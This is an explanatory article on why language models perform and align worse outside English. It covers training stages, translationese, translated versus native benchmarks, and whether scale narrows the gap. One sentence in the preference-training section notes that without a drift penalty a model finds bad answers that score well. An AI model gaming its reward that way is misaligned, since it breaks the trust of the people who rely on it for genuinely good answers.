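# The multilingual performance gap in large language models and why alignment lags outside English

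## How language models are trained, and what translation does to text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies build chat assistants on these models and offer them in dozens of languages, but a question in Swahili or Pashto often gets a worse answer than the same question in English. The training meant to make assistants helpful, truthful and safe also carries over unevenly to other languages. On some tests, the strongest models of 2026 have closed the gap or reversed it. Where it remains, the main suspected causes are a shortage of non-English training text and the use of translated text to make up for it. Translated tests may also make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

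In AI safety, alignment means training a model to do what people want (follow instructions, be truthful, refuse harmful requests), and also how well the model then does it. Researchers who work on multilingual models use the same word for matching a model's internal representations across languages, so that a Swahili sentence and its English translation produce similar patterns of numbers inside the model. A paper that reports excellent "cross-lingual alignment" in this second sense may not have tested whether the model refuses harmful requests.

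### One request in two languages

Suppose a farmer asks a language model, "How do I protect my maize from insects after the harvest? Answer in three steps." Another farmer sends the same model the same request in Swahili: *Ninawezaje kulinda mahindi yangu dhidi ya wadudu baada ya mavuno? Jibu kwa hatua tatu.* The model that answers both was trained in three stages.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, units that are often pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. If the tokens are $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, training changes $\theta$ so as to lower

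$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Each token adds one term to the sum, so a language shapes the model roughly in proportion to how much text it has in the training data, unless developers repeat its text.

Little Swahili text is available for training. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of continued pretraining for African languages, reports about 2.9 billion Swahili tokens across three large web collections. Google trained Gemma 7B, a small open model from 2024, on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Even if the three collections don't overlap, their Swahili would make up about one token in 2,000 of a training run that size. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because different models split text into tokens differently. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish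 Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) points out that large parts of the web text available in low-resource languages are translations, so some of the Swahili is probably not native data, meaning text first written in the language.

Most African languages have even less text than Swahili. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, rank Swahili third among African languages by Wikipedia articles and fourth by documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual web collection. Among the 14 African languages they compared, Swahili had the most text and the best results.

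A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Given the farmer's request, it may well produce another question, about beans. The training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. For a request $I$ and an answer $Y$, Chen and colleagues write the quantity that training lowers as $-\log P_\theta(Y \mid \mathcal{T}(I))$, where $\mathcal{T}$ puts the request into a fixed chat format. This is the same prediction exercise as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count.

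English has plenty of such pairs. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 for one dataset, Dolly. For Swahili, developers can machine-translate the English pairs or use a template to make an existing dataset look like a conversation. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) lists a templated question-answering set that covers Swahili and eleven other languages, but its answers average 15 characters. A model will not learn to write three steps about grain storage from answers that short.

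A third option is to use no instruction data in the language and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training a model in one language improves it in another. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, did this for Norwegian, which has about 5 million speakers and well-developed language technology but also lacks instruction data written from scratch. They tuned their model briefly on 1,000 English pairs, enough for it to learn the chat format, then went straight to the last stage.

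That last stage is preference training, which makes answers judged better more likely. In the version that Samuel and colleagues use, the model writes several answers $y$ to the same request $x$, and a scorer gives each one a reward $r(x,y)$. The scorer can be a reward model, which developers train to score answers the way human raters would, or an automated judge, which is an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. Training then looks for the $\theta$ that maximizes

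$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the stage. The second term measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Without this penalty, a model tends to find bad answers that score well. The method is on-policy because the model trains only on answers it has just produced.

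Much of what people mean by a safe answer enters here. An answer to the maize question that warns against putting garden insecticide on food grain should score above one that recommends whatever is in the shed. But someone or something has to make that judgement in Swahili. To see what happens when the scorer reads the language badly, it helps to look at how the scores become a training signal:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

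Say four answers score 3, 5, 5 and 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the best answer gets a push of +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get none. If the judge cannot tell the four apart and gives each a 5, the model learns nothing from them. A judge that guesses is worse, because dividing by the standard deviation turns small random differences between scores into pushes as large as the justified ones.

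Preference judgements by native speakers are at least as scarce as instruction data, and Samuel and colleagues assume that a lower-resource language has none. Their judge, a general multilingual model, graded Norwegian answers to machine-translated requests and could compare them with an English reference answer. This stage therefore also relied on English and translation, although the method was designed so that the model itself never trains on a translated answer.

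### Resource levels and the language gap

"Low-resource" describes how much usable digital text a language has, which depends surprisingly little on its number of speakers. A common measure is the scale from 0 to 5 that Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2020, based on catalogues of language data and on Wikipedia. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, note that Pashto, with about 45 to 55 million speakers, is at 1, while Greek is at 3, ahead of nearly 95% of the world's languages. Singh and colleagues fold the scale into three groups: classes 4 and 5 are high-resource, class 3 is mid-resource, and everything below is low-resource. The boundaries between these groups are loose, and their paper lists Turkish and Portuguese as high-resource in one place and as mid-resource in another.

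The language gap puts a number on the difference in results. For a language $L$ and a given task,

$$G_L = S_{\text{English}} - S_L ,$$

where $S$ is the model's score. With invented figures: a model gets 410 of 500 four-option questions right in English, or 82%, and 320 of the same 500 right in Swahili, or 64%. The gap is 18 points. Blind guessing would earn 25%, so the model keeps 39 of the 57 points by which it beat chance in English, roughly two thirds. If it scores 84% in Spanish, the gap for Spanish is −2.

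The formula also works for alignment, as long as a higher score is better. A model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 80 of the same requests in Swahili has a gap of 15 points.

An eighteen-point gap in test scores can come from different failures. The model may misunderstand the language and explain how to spray maize that is still standing in the field. It may understand the question but lack the knowledge. Asking again in English is a partial check for this, since a correct English answer means that the model has the knowledge but the Swahili question fails to bring it out. The model may understand the question and have the knowledge but break the instruction, giving five steps when the farmer wanted three, or giving the three steps in English. Or it may give three correct steps in Swahili that no Swahili speaker would write. This last answer lacks what Samuel and colleagues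 call fluency, which they define as independent of whether the answer is true. A multiple-choice test records only a letter, so bad prose does not lower the score.

Single scores that mix these failures are common. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in many languages and used software to check whether it replied in the same language. It usually did for French, Portuguese and Swahili, but often did not for Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. The researchers acknowledge that a low score on this check can mean a refusal, a reply in English or a misread prompt. These are three different problems for a user, and a refusal might even be the right response.

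### What translation leaves behind

Translation turns up at every stage above, so it matters what it does to a text. The obvious worry is mistakes, but linguists have known for decades that a translation without any mistakes still differs from original writing. They call the difference translationese. Gellerstam (1986), in *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*, noticed that English likes to combine an adjective with an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can carry this over word by word:

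*En fånig sak hände.* ("A silly thing happened.")

*Något fånigt hände.* ("Something silly happened.")

Both sentences are grammatical and faithful, but Swedes writing in Swedish tend to prefer the second, and translated novels contain more sentences of the first kind than original ones do. Translation is therefore detectable from how often the construction appears across a text, since any single instance could also occur in original Swedish.

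Translation noise, by contrast, is actual error, such as wrong meanings, lost constraints or broken formatting. Kunz and colleagues found a translation system that turned the admiring "this dope watch" into *den här knarkklockan*, "this drug watch". A Swedish reader can still understand the example about the silly thing, but is misinformed by the one about the drug watch.

Scholars have explained translationese in two ways. Gideon Toury stressed interference, in which features of the source language carry over into the translation. Mona Baker stressed effects of translation itself, whatever the source language. One is simplification, in which translators tend to use plainer wording and a smaller vocabulary. Another is explicitation, which means spelling out what the original left implicit, for instance by adding a "therefore".

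Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, tested both accounts on speeches from the European Parliament, some originally in English and others translated into English from five languages. They gave a statistical classifier only the frequencies of 300 function words, such as "the" and "of", so that it could not rely on a speech's topic. It distinguished translated from original passages with 96.7% accuracy. In a separate experiment, it also identified the source language of translated passages 92.7% of the time, which would be impossible if all translations into English differed from original English in the same way.

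A classifier trained on translations from one source language and tested on translations from another was 84.5% to 91.5% accurate when both languages were among French, Italian and Spanish. When either was Finnish, accuracy mostly fell to around 60%, still better than chance. Translations therefore share some features regardless of source language, but much of translationese depends on the source language. The word counts fit Baker's explicitation, since "therefore" was nearly twice as frequent in the translated speeches as in the originals, and "moreover" more than four times as frequent. "He" appeared less than half as often, perhaps because translators replaced it with a noun such as "the minister".

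The claim that translation simplifies text has held up less well. Volansky and colleagues, in *On the Features of Translationese* (2015), trained classifiers on one type of feature at a time and found that some supposedly universal marks of translation did no better than chance. Valentini and colleagues list several of the accuracies, including 65% for average sentence length, a measure of simplification, 72% for variety of vocabulary, and 98% for sequences of three parts of speech, which pick up the grammar of the source language. This suggests that the main thing to look for in a model trained on text translated from English is English sentence structure with foreign words, more than generally simple prose.

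Better translation systems reduce both noise and translationese but don't eliminate either. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 sentences that an older system had translated awkwardly and gave them to GPT-5 to translate. A native speaker found GPT-5's translations as acceptable as a human's in about 40% of cases. The sentences were selected for difficulty, so the rate should be higher on everyday text.

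The third defect, which no translator can repair, is knowledge mismatch: translated data carries the topics and facts of the culture it came from. When Singh and colleagues picked 200 English prompts from Dolly to translate as a test, they threw out a question about why Americans call their game football when the players mostly use their hands, and another about which Australian cities lie on which coast. Both translate well into Swahili, but hardly anyone writing in Swahili would ask them. A model trained on thousands of such examples practises answering questions about American sport but not about storing maize.

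One prompt in the same set shows how noise and mismatch can combine. It asked which of two words names a species of fish, "bleak" or "weary". The machine translated them into Spanish as *desanimado* and *cansado*, roughly "discouraged" and "tired", so neither option named a fish. A professional editor put in *alburno*, the Spanish name of the fish, which made the question answerable but removed the trick, which relied on "bleak" looking like an adjective.

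Professional editors reviewed the translated test in six languages. They changed 41% of the prompts in Arabic and 86.5% in Russian. They had been told to fix overly literal phrases as well as real mistakes, so these percentages are not error rates. Many prompts could also be changed without much rewriting. In French, the editors changed 84.5% of the prompts but less than 6% of the words, compared with more than a third of the words in Russian.

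### Why developers translate anyway

The alternative to translation, having people write requests and answers in their own language, is slow and expensive. *Aya Model* (2024) describes open-ended instruction data as hard to get from people in any language, and harder still outside English. Singh and colleagues document the largest attempt so far, which took about a year and registered 2,997 people in 119 countries. Volunteers wrote new pairs, edited existing ones and rated each other's work on a purpose-built website with a leaderboard. The site also had to work on phones, which accounted for nearly half the visits. The project produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote about two thirds of them from scratch and produced the rest by editing, and close to 4% of all pairs began as machine translations.

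That averages about 3,100 pairs per language, but the counts vary widely. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. Russian accounts for 13% of the documents in FineWeb2, yet Chen and colleagues found only 423 Russian pairs to train on. The amount of data depended on who volunteered. One person wrote all the Zulu pairs, and in twelve languages the five most active people supplied every example. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started well but had to withdraw when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Quality varied too. One prolific contributor submitted 3,684 entries, and in at least some of them the "request" was a passage copied from a text and the "answer" was the next passage.

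The volunteers were unpaid, but the professional editors who corrected the test prompts earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour. If each of the volunteers' 204,114 pairs took five minutes, paying them at that rate would have cost around half a million Canadian dollars, not counting organizing or checking. The project also used a model to translate 19 English datasets into 101 languages. Together with templated data, this produced 513 million pairs, about 2,500 times as many as in the volunteers' dataset.

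The defects of translated data may not matter much if the "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a strong pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs and learns mainly the format of a good answer from instruction tuning. A few thousand stilted examples about American football could then teach a model to answer in Swahili without making its answers stilted or American. Chen and colleagues tested this and found that the result depends partly on whether the test itself is a translation.

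## How large the gap is on benchmarks, and how translated tests distort it

Many published language gaps come from translated tests based on MMLU, an English set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. These tests include MMMLU in 14 languages, MMLU-ProX in 29 and Global MMLU in 42. Every language gets the same questions, so a developer can measure a gap by subtracting one score from another. But translation leaves the subject matter unchanged, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) classes the content of all three tests as US-centric. Test makers can instead collect questions that people wrote in the language itself, for local exams or local readers. Some developers now look beyond translated American questions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers both Global MMLU and MILU, a test centred on knowledge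 about India.

The gap on translated tests used to be very large. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 80.3% on school science questions in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 6.1% in Amharic. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer in Amharic. GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic, still a gap of 51 points.

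Translating a test adds an error of its own. Suppose a model is equally good in Swahili and English, and translation ruins 5 questions in every 100. If the test began in English, the Swahili version is the damaged one, and the model appears to have a gap of 5 points. If the test began in Swahili and someone translated it into English for comparison, the same model appears to have a gap of −5. With $t$ for the points lost to translation,

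$$G_{\text{measured}} = \begin{cases} G + t & \text{if the test began in English,}\\ G - t & \text{if it began in the other language.}\end{cases}$$

$t$ is usually positive, but not always. For example, the Spanish version of the "bleak" fish question was easier than the English one.

### What breaks in translation

Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, describe in unusual detail how a test can go wrong. They translated IFEval into 14 Indic languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Sanskrit. IFEval is an English test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in three paragraphs" or "use this word twice".

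Some instructions make no sense after translation. Hindi script has no capital letters, so "write everything in capitals" is impossible unless the prompt also asks for a reply in English, which was unnecessary in the original. Starting an answer with a particular word may be ungrammatical in a language with a different word order. Required keywords cause a less visible problem. The checking program stores the keyword separately from the prompt, and a translation system may translate the word differently on its own than in a sentence. A model that follows the prompt then fails the check. The translation system also followed some prompts instead of translating them. Given a text that began with a request to summarize, it wrote the summary.

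Jayakumar and colleagues translated the keywords first, inserted them into the English prompts and then translated the rest. They replaced references to the American president with references to the Indian prime minister, dropped 51 of the 541 prompts, and had native speakers check the remainder. Only 321 prompts were correct in all 14 languages. Skipping this work lowers scores outside English for reasons unrelated to the model. Jayakumar and colleagues cite an earlier 30-language test, Marco-Bench-MIF, whose developers found that plain machine translation understated accuracy by 7–22% compared with localized prompts. Translated tests can also hide the harm done by translated training data, because the model was trained on text with the same defects.

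Writing new prompts from native material avoids these problems but leaves no English version for comparison. Jayakumar and colleagues also built such a set, using Google's Gemini 2.5 to write requests around passages of Indic text. Llama 3.1-8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, scores 64.1% on this set, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 62.6%, although on the translated prompts Llama scores 38.2% and Gemini 90.0%. The native set uses only six types of instruction, and a quirk in those types or in how they are checked seems a likelier explanation for the odd ranking than Llama being better at native prompts.

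### Exam questions from 86 countries

INCLUDE-2.0 is the largest attempt so far to measure the gap with questions collected in each language rather than translated from English. Romanou and colleagues worked with native speakers to collect over 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from school and university exams, professional certification and tests for licences such as driving. About 78% of the questions were not already in a public benchmark. Contributors chose between co-authorship and a payment starting at 50 to 70 US cents per question. The number of questions per language is as uneven as in volunteer projects: Persian has 24,102, Slovak has 130, and Swahili has 491, nearly all from Kenya.

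OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted every question into one of four types. A region-agnostic question, such as one about physics, has the same answer everywhere. A region-conditional question, such as one about the speed limit, has different right answers in different places. A region-anchored question asks for a fixed fact about a place, such as its capital city, that English reference works cover. A region-embedded question also has one fixed answer, but mostly local sources record it, as with a folk instrument or a way of cooking. The borders between types are blurry. Two people who independently labelled 100 questions agreed on 76% of them, and GPT-5.5 agreed with each person on an average of 79.5%.

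GPT-5.5 also translated every question into English, so each model could be tested on both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages, for two models at opposite ends of the range.

| Question type | Llama 3.1-8B, original | English | Gap | Gemini 3.5 Flash, original | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 37.5 | 53.8 | 16.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 | −5.6 |
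| Region-conditional | 36.9 | 43.6 | 6.7 | 77.7 | 69.7 | −8.0 |
| Region-anchored | 38.4 | 57.6 | 19.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 | −4.7 |
| Region-embedded | 29.5 | 35.4 | 5.9 | 75.2 | 63.3 | −11.9 |
| All questions | 34.7 | 47.0 | 12.3 | 79.7 | 71.2 | −8.5 |

Llama followed the usual pattern, beating guessing by 22 points in English but only 9.7 in the original languages. Gemini did better in the original languages on every type of question. The other three commercial models in the study also did better overall in the original languages (GPT-5.5 by 6.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.3 and GPT-5.4-mini by 3.3). Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download, only Google's Gemma 4-31B did so, by 2.6 points. Newer models have since come out, including those Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

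The differences behind these averages are spread across many languages. For each model and language, Romanou and colleagues counted the region-specific questions (every type except region-agnostic) that the model got right in only one version, and tested whether the split could be due to chance. For the four commercial models, 210 of 355 combinations showed a significant difference, and 208 of those favoured the original language. For the open-weight models, 855 of 1,800 were significant, and 674 of those favoured English.

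### Right in one language, wrong in the other

Each question has two versions, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows the approximate percentage of region-specific questions with each outcome. The last row shows the percentages for a model that guesses blindly both times.

| | Both right | Original only | English only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
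| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| Blind guessing | 6 | 19 | 19 | 56 |

Random guessing would produce an even higher "original only" figure than Llama's, so that figure is not good evidence of knowledge that Llama can reach only in the original language. The difference between the two middle columns is more informative. It equals the language gap, which is about 11 points for Llama and −10 for Gemini.

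The "English only" column raises a question about weak models. Llama might answer a question about Ghanaian history in English and miss it in Twi because it reads Twi badly. Or it might read the Twi well enough but have learned the fact from English text and be unable to retrieve it from a Twi prompt. To separate these, Romanou and colleagues define $D$ as the share of questions right in English that the model then gets wrong in the original language, and compute it once for region-specific questions and once for region-agnostic ones:

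$$D = P(\text{wrong in original} \mid \text{right in English}), \qquad \Delta = D_{\text{spec}} - D_{\text{agn}}.$$

This is a difference-in-differences measure, which economists use to remove background effects. Answering a physics question in Twi requires knowing Twi but no facts about Ghana, so $D_{\text{agn}}$ represents general difficulty with the language, and subtracting it leaves the part of the gap specific to regional knowledge. Lucky guesses in English raise both terms by similar amounts, so they mostly cancel.

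For Llama 3.1-8B, $\Delta$ is 57.5 − 54.2 = 3.3 points. The largest value for any model is 5.8, for Qwen 3-32B, and Gemini's is −1.2. So poor reading, along with some luck in the English answers, explains nearly all the cases where Llama answers a question correctly in English but not in Twi. Even 3.3 points may be an overestimate, because regional questions are full of rare names and terms. If that makes them harder to read than physics questions, $\Delta$ counts the extra difficulty as missing access to facts.

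### Better recall or bad English

None of this explains Gemini's reversal, because $\Delta$ measures only the answers lost in going from English to another language. The reversal has two main possible explanations. A model that learned about a Georgian instrument from Georgian text may recall the fact more easily when the question is in Georgian. Alternatively, GPT-5.5 may have damaged the questions when translating them into English, which is the $G - t$ case above. Romanou and colleagues did not have people check all the translations, and they leave the cause open. They also mention the mix of training data, sensitivity to the prompt and how models split text into tokens.

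Recall of regional facts should make no difference on region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics or physics. Yet three of the four commercial models do worse in English on these questions too, by 5.6 points (Gemini), 2.7 (GPT-5.5) and 1.0 (Claude), while GPT-5.4-mini does 1.1 points better. Something other than regional recall must therefore be lowering the English scores, and damage from translation is probably the cause.

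On region-agnostic questions, the four commercial models score between 72.1% and 81.1% in the original languages and between 73.2% and 76.0% in English. The narrower range in English also suggests that the same faulty translations affected all four models and limited how high even the best one could score.

Translation alone could also produce the whole reversal. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English. Llama 3.1-8B understands many of the 91 original languages poorly, so it benefits from a much stronger model's interpretation of the questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, judging by its scores, understands these languages at least as well as GPT-5.5 does, so translation doesn't help it and exposes it to GPT-5.5's mistakes. Language exams make this worse, because a question about Georgian spelling or synonyms may have no sensible English version, and "Language and linguistics" is the largest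 subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions.

Scores drop more in English on region-embedded questions than on region-agnostic ones, so translation damage of the kind seen in physics questions does not explain the whole drop. The extra drop is similar for all four commercial models: 6.3 points for Gemini, 6.4 for GPT-5.5, 5.2 for Claude and 7.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. It fits the recall account, but it could also arise because dishes and rituals are harder to translate than physics.

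A comparison within one language is somewhat more informative. Averaged over 22 models, region-specific questions from mainland China have a gap of −3.6 points, while those from Hong Kong have a gap of +1.2. GPT-5.5 translated both from Chinese, so general weakness in Chinese cannot explain the difference. However, the exams differ in subject, and Hong Kong uses traditional characters. Recall and translation probably both contribute, and the −8.5 points should not be taken as a measure of how much better Gemini is in other languages than in English. If professional translators retranslated a few hundred questions of each type, researchers could estimate the two effects separately.

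### Where the questions themselves may be at fault

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group do no better than chance in either language. Among region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% are knowledge-dark overall, compared with 34.2% of those from Ghana and 30.0% of those from Nigeria. On about half of the knowledge-dark questions from each of these countries, the models did significantly worse than chance. Ignorance alone would not cause that, so the models may share a misconception or the answer key may be wrong. Missing training text is the natural explanation for the rest.

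Wrong answer keys or badly extracted questions would also explain some strange results for whole languages. Galician is closely related to Portuguese and has plenty of usable text by the standards of this collection, yet the highest score is 31.7%, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall. In Oromo, the highest score is 27.0%, from the tiny Gemma 3-4B, one of the weakest models, while Gemini gets 23.3%. The ranking of models in Oromo has practically no correlation with the ranking elsewhere, which suggests that the Oromo test measures very little.

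For the same reason, the scores should not be used to rank languages. Each language's exams differ in subject and difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages. Comparing models within a language is safer and sometimes useful. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in only 55 of the 91 languages, and someone choosing a model for Azerbaijani or Dutch might do slightly better with GPT-5.5.

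### Languages that beat English

A negative gap also appears in a test first written in English, where translation noise should favour English. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, used 40 short scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question. One scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the model has to judge whether Mary tricked Lucy. Answering requires tracking who did what to whom, but no knowledge of the world. Native-speaker linguists adapted the items into 11 more languages, and 40 native speakers of each language also took the test. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 (from xAI) and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek), running each 40 times in each language.

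| Accuracy (%) | English | Spanish | Italian | Catalan | Turkish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 94 | 89 | 92 | 78 | 59 |
| Grok-3 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 87 | 85 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 91 | 93 | 77 | 88 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of twelve languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was one of five top languages with no significant differences between them. People did about equally well in every language, so the Spanish items were not easier for them. People did best in Japanese, where the models scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

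Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language's share of the internet determines how well a model handles it. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, an August 2026 article by the economist Daniel Mahler, compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all addresses, and Mahler argues that models will be less accurate for languages that are scarce online. He tested no models, however, and although his argument may well hold for Twi, web share would not predict that GPT-4o scores 10 points higher in Catalan than in English.

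Moskvina and colleagues found that a language's similarity to Spanish predicted accuracy better than its similarity to English. They suggest that tokenization may suit Romance languages, but they did not test this. Grammar could also matter, because Spanish puts the word *a* before a human object, which marks who is being deceived. But Japanese also marks its objects, so this cannot be the full explanation. The study is good evidence that English is not always the best-performing language. It is weak evidence that Spanish generally performs best, because it used only 40 items built on the same pattern and three models from 2024 and 2025.

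### How the gap changes with the skill

Understanding two clauses about deception is a narrow skill, so a model's gap on it may differ from its gap on other tasks. Llama 3.1-8B has a gap of 16.3 points on INCLUDE-2.0's region-agnostic questions and 43.4 points on IndicIFEval's translated instructions (81.6% in English, 38.2% on average in the Indic languages). Outside English, instruction following seems to suffer far more than knowledge does.

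Much of that contrast comes from the format of the tests. A multiple-choice score cannot fall much below 25%, which limits how large the gap can get, whereas a model that ignores its instructions can score close to zero on an instruction-following test. If only points above chance are counted, Llama keeps 43% of its English performance on the region-agnostic questions and 47% on the instruction-following test. For Gemma 3-4B, the share is 73% on both. The match is partly luck, because the tests cover different languages and some instructions are easy to satisfy by accident. Even so, comparing raw gaps across tests can be misleading.

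Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. Jayakumar and colleagues found that models followed formatting instructions fairly well in the Indic languages and reliably avoided forbidden words, but often left out required ones. The largest shortfall in Hindi was on instructions written in Hindi that asked for a reply in English, where the models scored 28 points below their English results, compared with 11 to 16 points below for other kinds of instruction. Some models kept writing in Hindi, while others switched to English but broke the rule about capitals. These models write English better than any other language, so they failed to connect a request in Hindi to behaviour they had mastered in English. Safety tests would have to show whether refusals fail in the same way.

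Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) isolated this link more cleanly in *IFMTBench*. Their tasks require a model to translate a text under conditions, such as keeping a web page's structure intact or using a client's glossary. They kept the text, source language and target language fixed and wrote the instruction in English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. Scores for obeying the conditions varied more with the language of the instruction than scores for translation quality did. A model could evidently translate when instructed in Korean but still miss the glossary rule.

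In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat test a wider range of skills: chat, instruction following, mathematics, general knowledge, code and translation. They report that open-weight models vary substantially across both tasks and languages. They argue that translated tests suit only some of these skills, and that testing local knowledge, cultural context or the use of software tools may require new questions.

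### Whether scale closes the gap

The gap might go away by itself if it shrinks as models get larger, but studies appear to disagree on whether it does. Romanou and colleagues found no reliable narrowing in larger open-weight models, while Jayakumar and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found that the gap generally narrows.

Romanou and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the region-agnostic questions. Leaving out its adjustments for model family, language and individual question, it is

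$$\operatorname{logit} p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P + \beta_2 c + \beta_3\, c \log P .$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and $c$ is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The estimate for $\beta_2$ is −0.371, so a model of average size does worse in the original language. A positive $\beta_3$ would mean that the gap narrows as models get larger. The estimate is 0.079, with an interval from −0.214 to 0.447. This interval includes no effect, a widening gap, and narrowing fast enough to close the average gap in one step of $\log P$, so the analysis does not establish whether scale helps.

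Several models were tested on both INCLUDE-2.0 and IndicIFEval, so their gaps on the two benchmarks can be compared. The gaps are in points, and those for INCLUDE-2.0 cover only region-agnostic questions. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Family | Size | Gap, INCLUDE-2.0 | Gap, IndicIFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 9.2 | 21.8 |
| | 12B | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| | 27B | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B | 9.6 | 25.5 |
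| | 14B | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| | 32B | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 16.3 | 43.4 |
| | 70B | 10.1 | 27.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 16.5 | 46.0 |
| | 32B | 13.0 | 38.5 |

In all four families, the gap shrinks with size on both tests. The exception in INCLUDE-2.0 is Apertus, a Swiss family whose gap is 9.2 points at both 8B and 70B, but its 70B model is hardly more accurate in English than its 8B model. The two studies' raw scores are therefore much more consistent than their conclusions.

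The estimate of $\beta_3$ is probably uncertain partly because the statistical model included very small language models, down to 0.27B. A language model too weak to beat guessing in any language has no gap. As model size increases, performance tends to improve in English first, so the gap widens before it narrows. On IndicIFEval, for example, the gap for Meta's Llama 3.2 widens from 35.9 points at 1B to 50.7 at 3B. A straight line fitted to both the widening and the narrowing can be flat.

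In IFMTBench, too, the gap widens and then narrows as models grow, though the headline figures don't show this. Sun and colleagues report the spread between the best and worst instruction languages as a percentage of a model's average score. For tasks with a single condition, the spread is 26.9% for Qwen3.5 0.8B and 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 15 models. For tasks with several conditions, it is 53.8% and 1.2%. These percentages fall partly because the average score they are divided by is higher for stronger models. Measured in points, the Qwen3.5 spread on tasks with several conditions is 4 at 0.8B, where the model fails nearly every task, 10 at 2B, and 3 to 4 from 4B upwards.

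The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and the languages they cover. IFMTBench covers seven languages with a large presence online, and most of the narrowing with scale happens by 4B parameters. IndicIFEval covers 14 languages, including Sanskrit and Odia, and the best open-weight models still have gaps of 12 points or more on it. Among commercial models, GPT-5 has an average gap of 6.1 points on IndicIFEval, with a gap of only 2.2 in Hindi but 14.6 in Sanskrit. A developer could reasonably conclude from IFMTBench that scale has nearly solved the problem, even though the gap in Sanskrit remains large.

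Size is also a poor guide to the gap when the models come from different developers. On IndicIFEval, Gemma 3-27B has a gap of 12.1 points, less than half the 27.9 points of Llama 3.1-70B. Meta's later Llama 3.3-70B is the same size as Llama 3.1-70B but has a gap of 19.6 points. On INCLUDE-2.0's region-agnostic questions, the gap fell from 4.0 points in Gemma 3-27B to 1.2 in the slightly larger Gemma 4-31B. Some of that drop may come from reasoning before answering, which Romanou and colleagues turned on for Gemma 4. Jayakumar and colleagues found that turning on reasoning narrowed the gap in every Qwen 3 model except the smallest, where it made almost no difference. But Llama 3.3 has no reasoning mode, so its improvement must come from how Meta trained it.

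## Counts of training text and tokens by language

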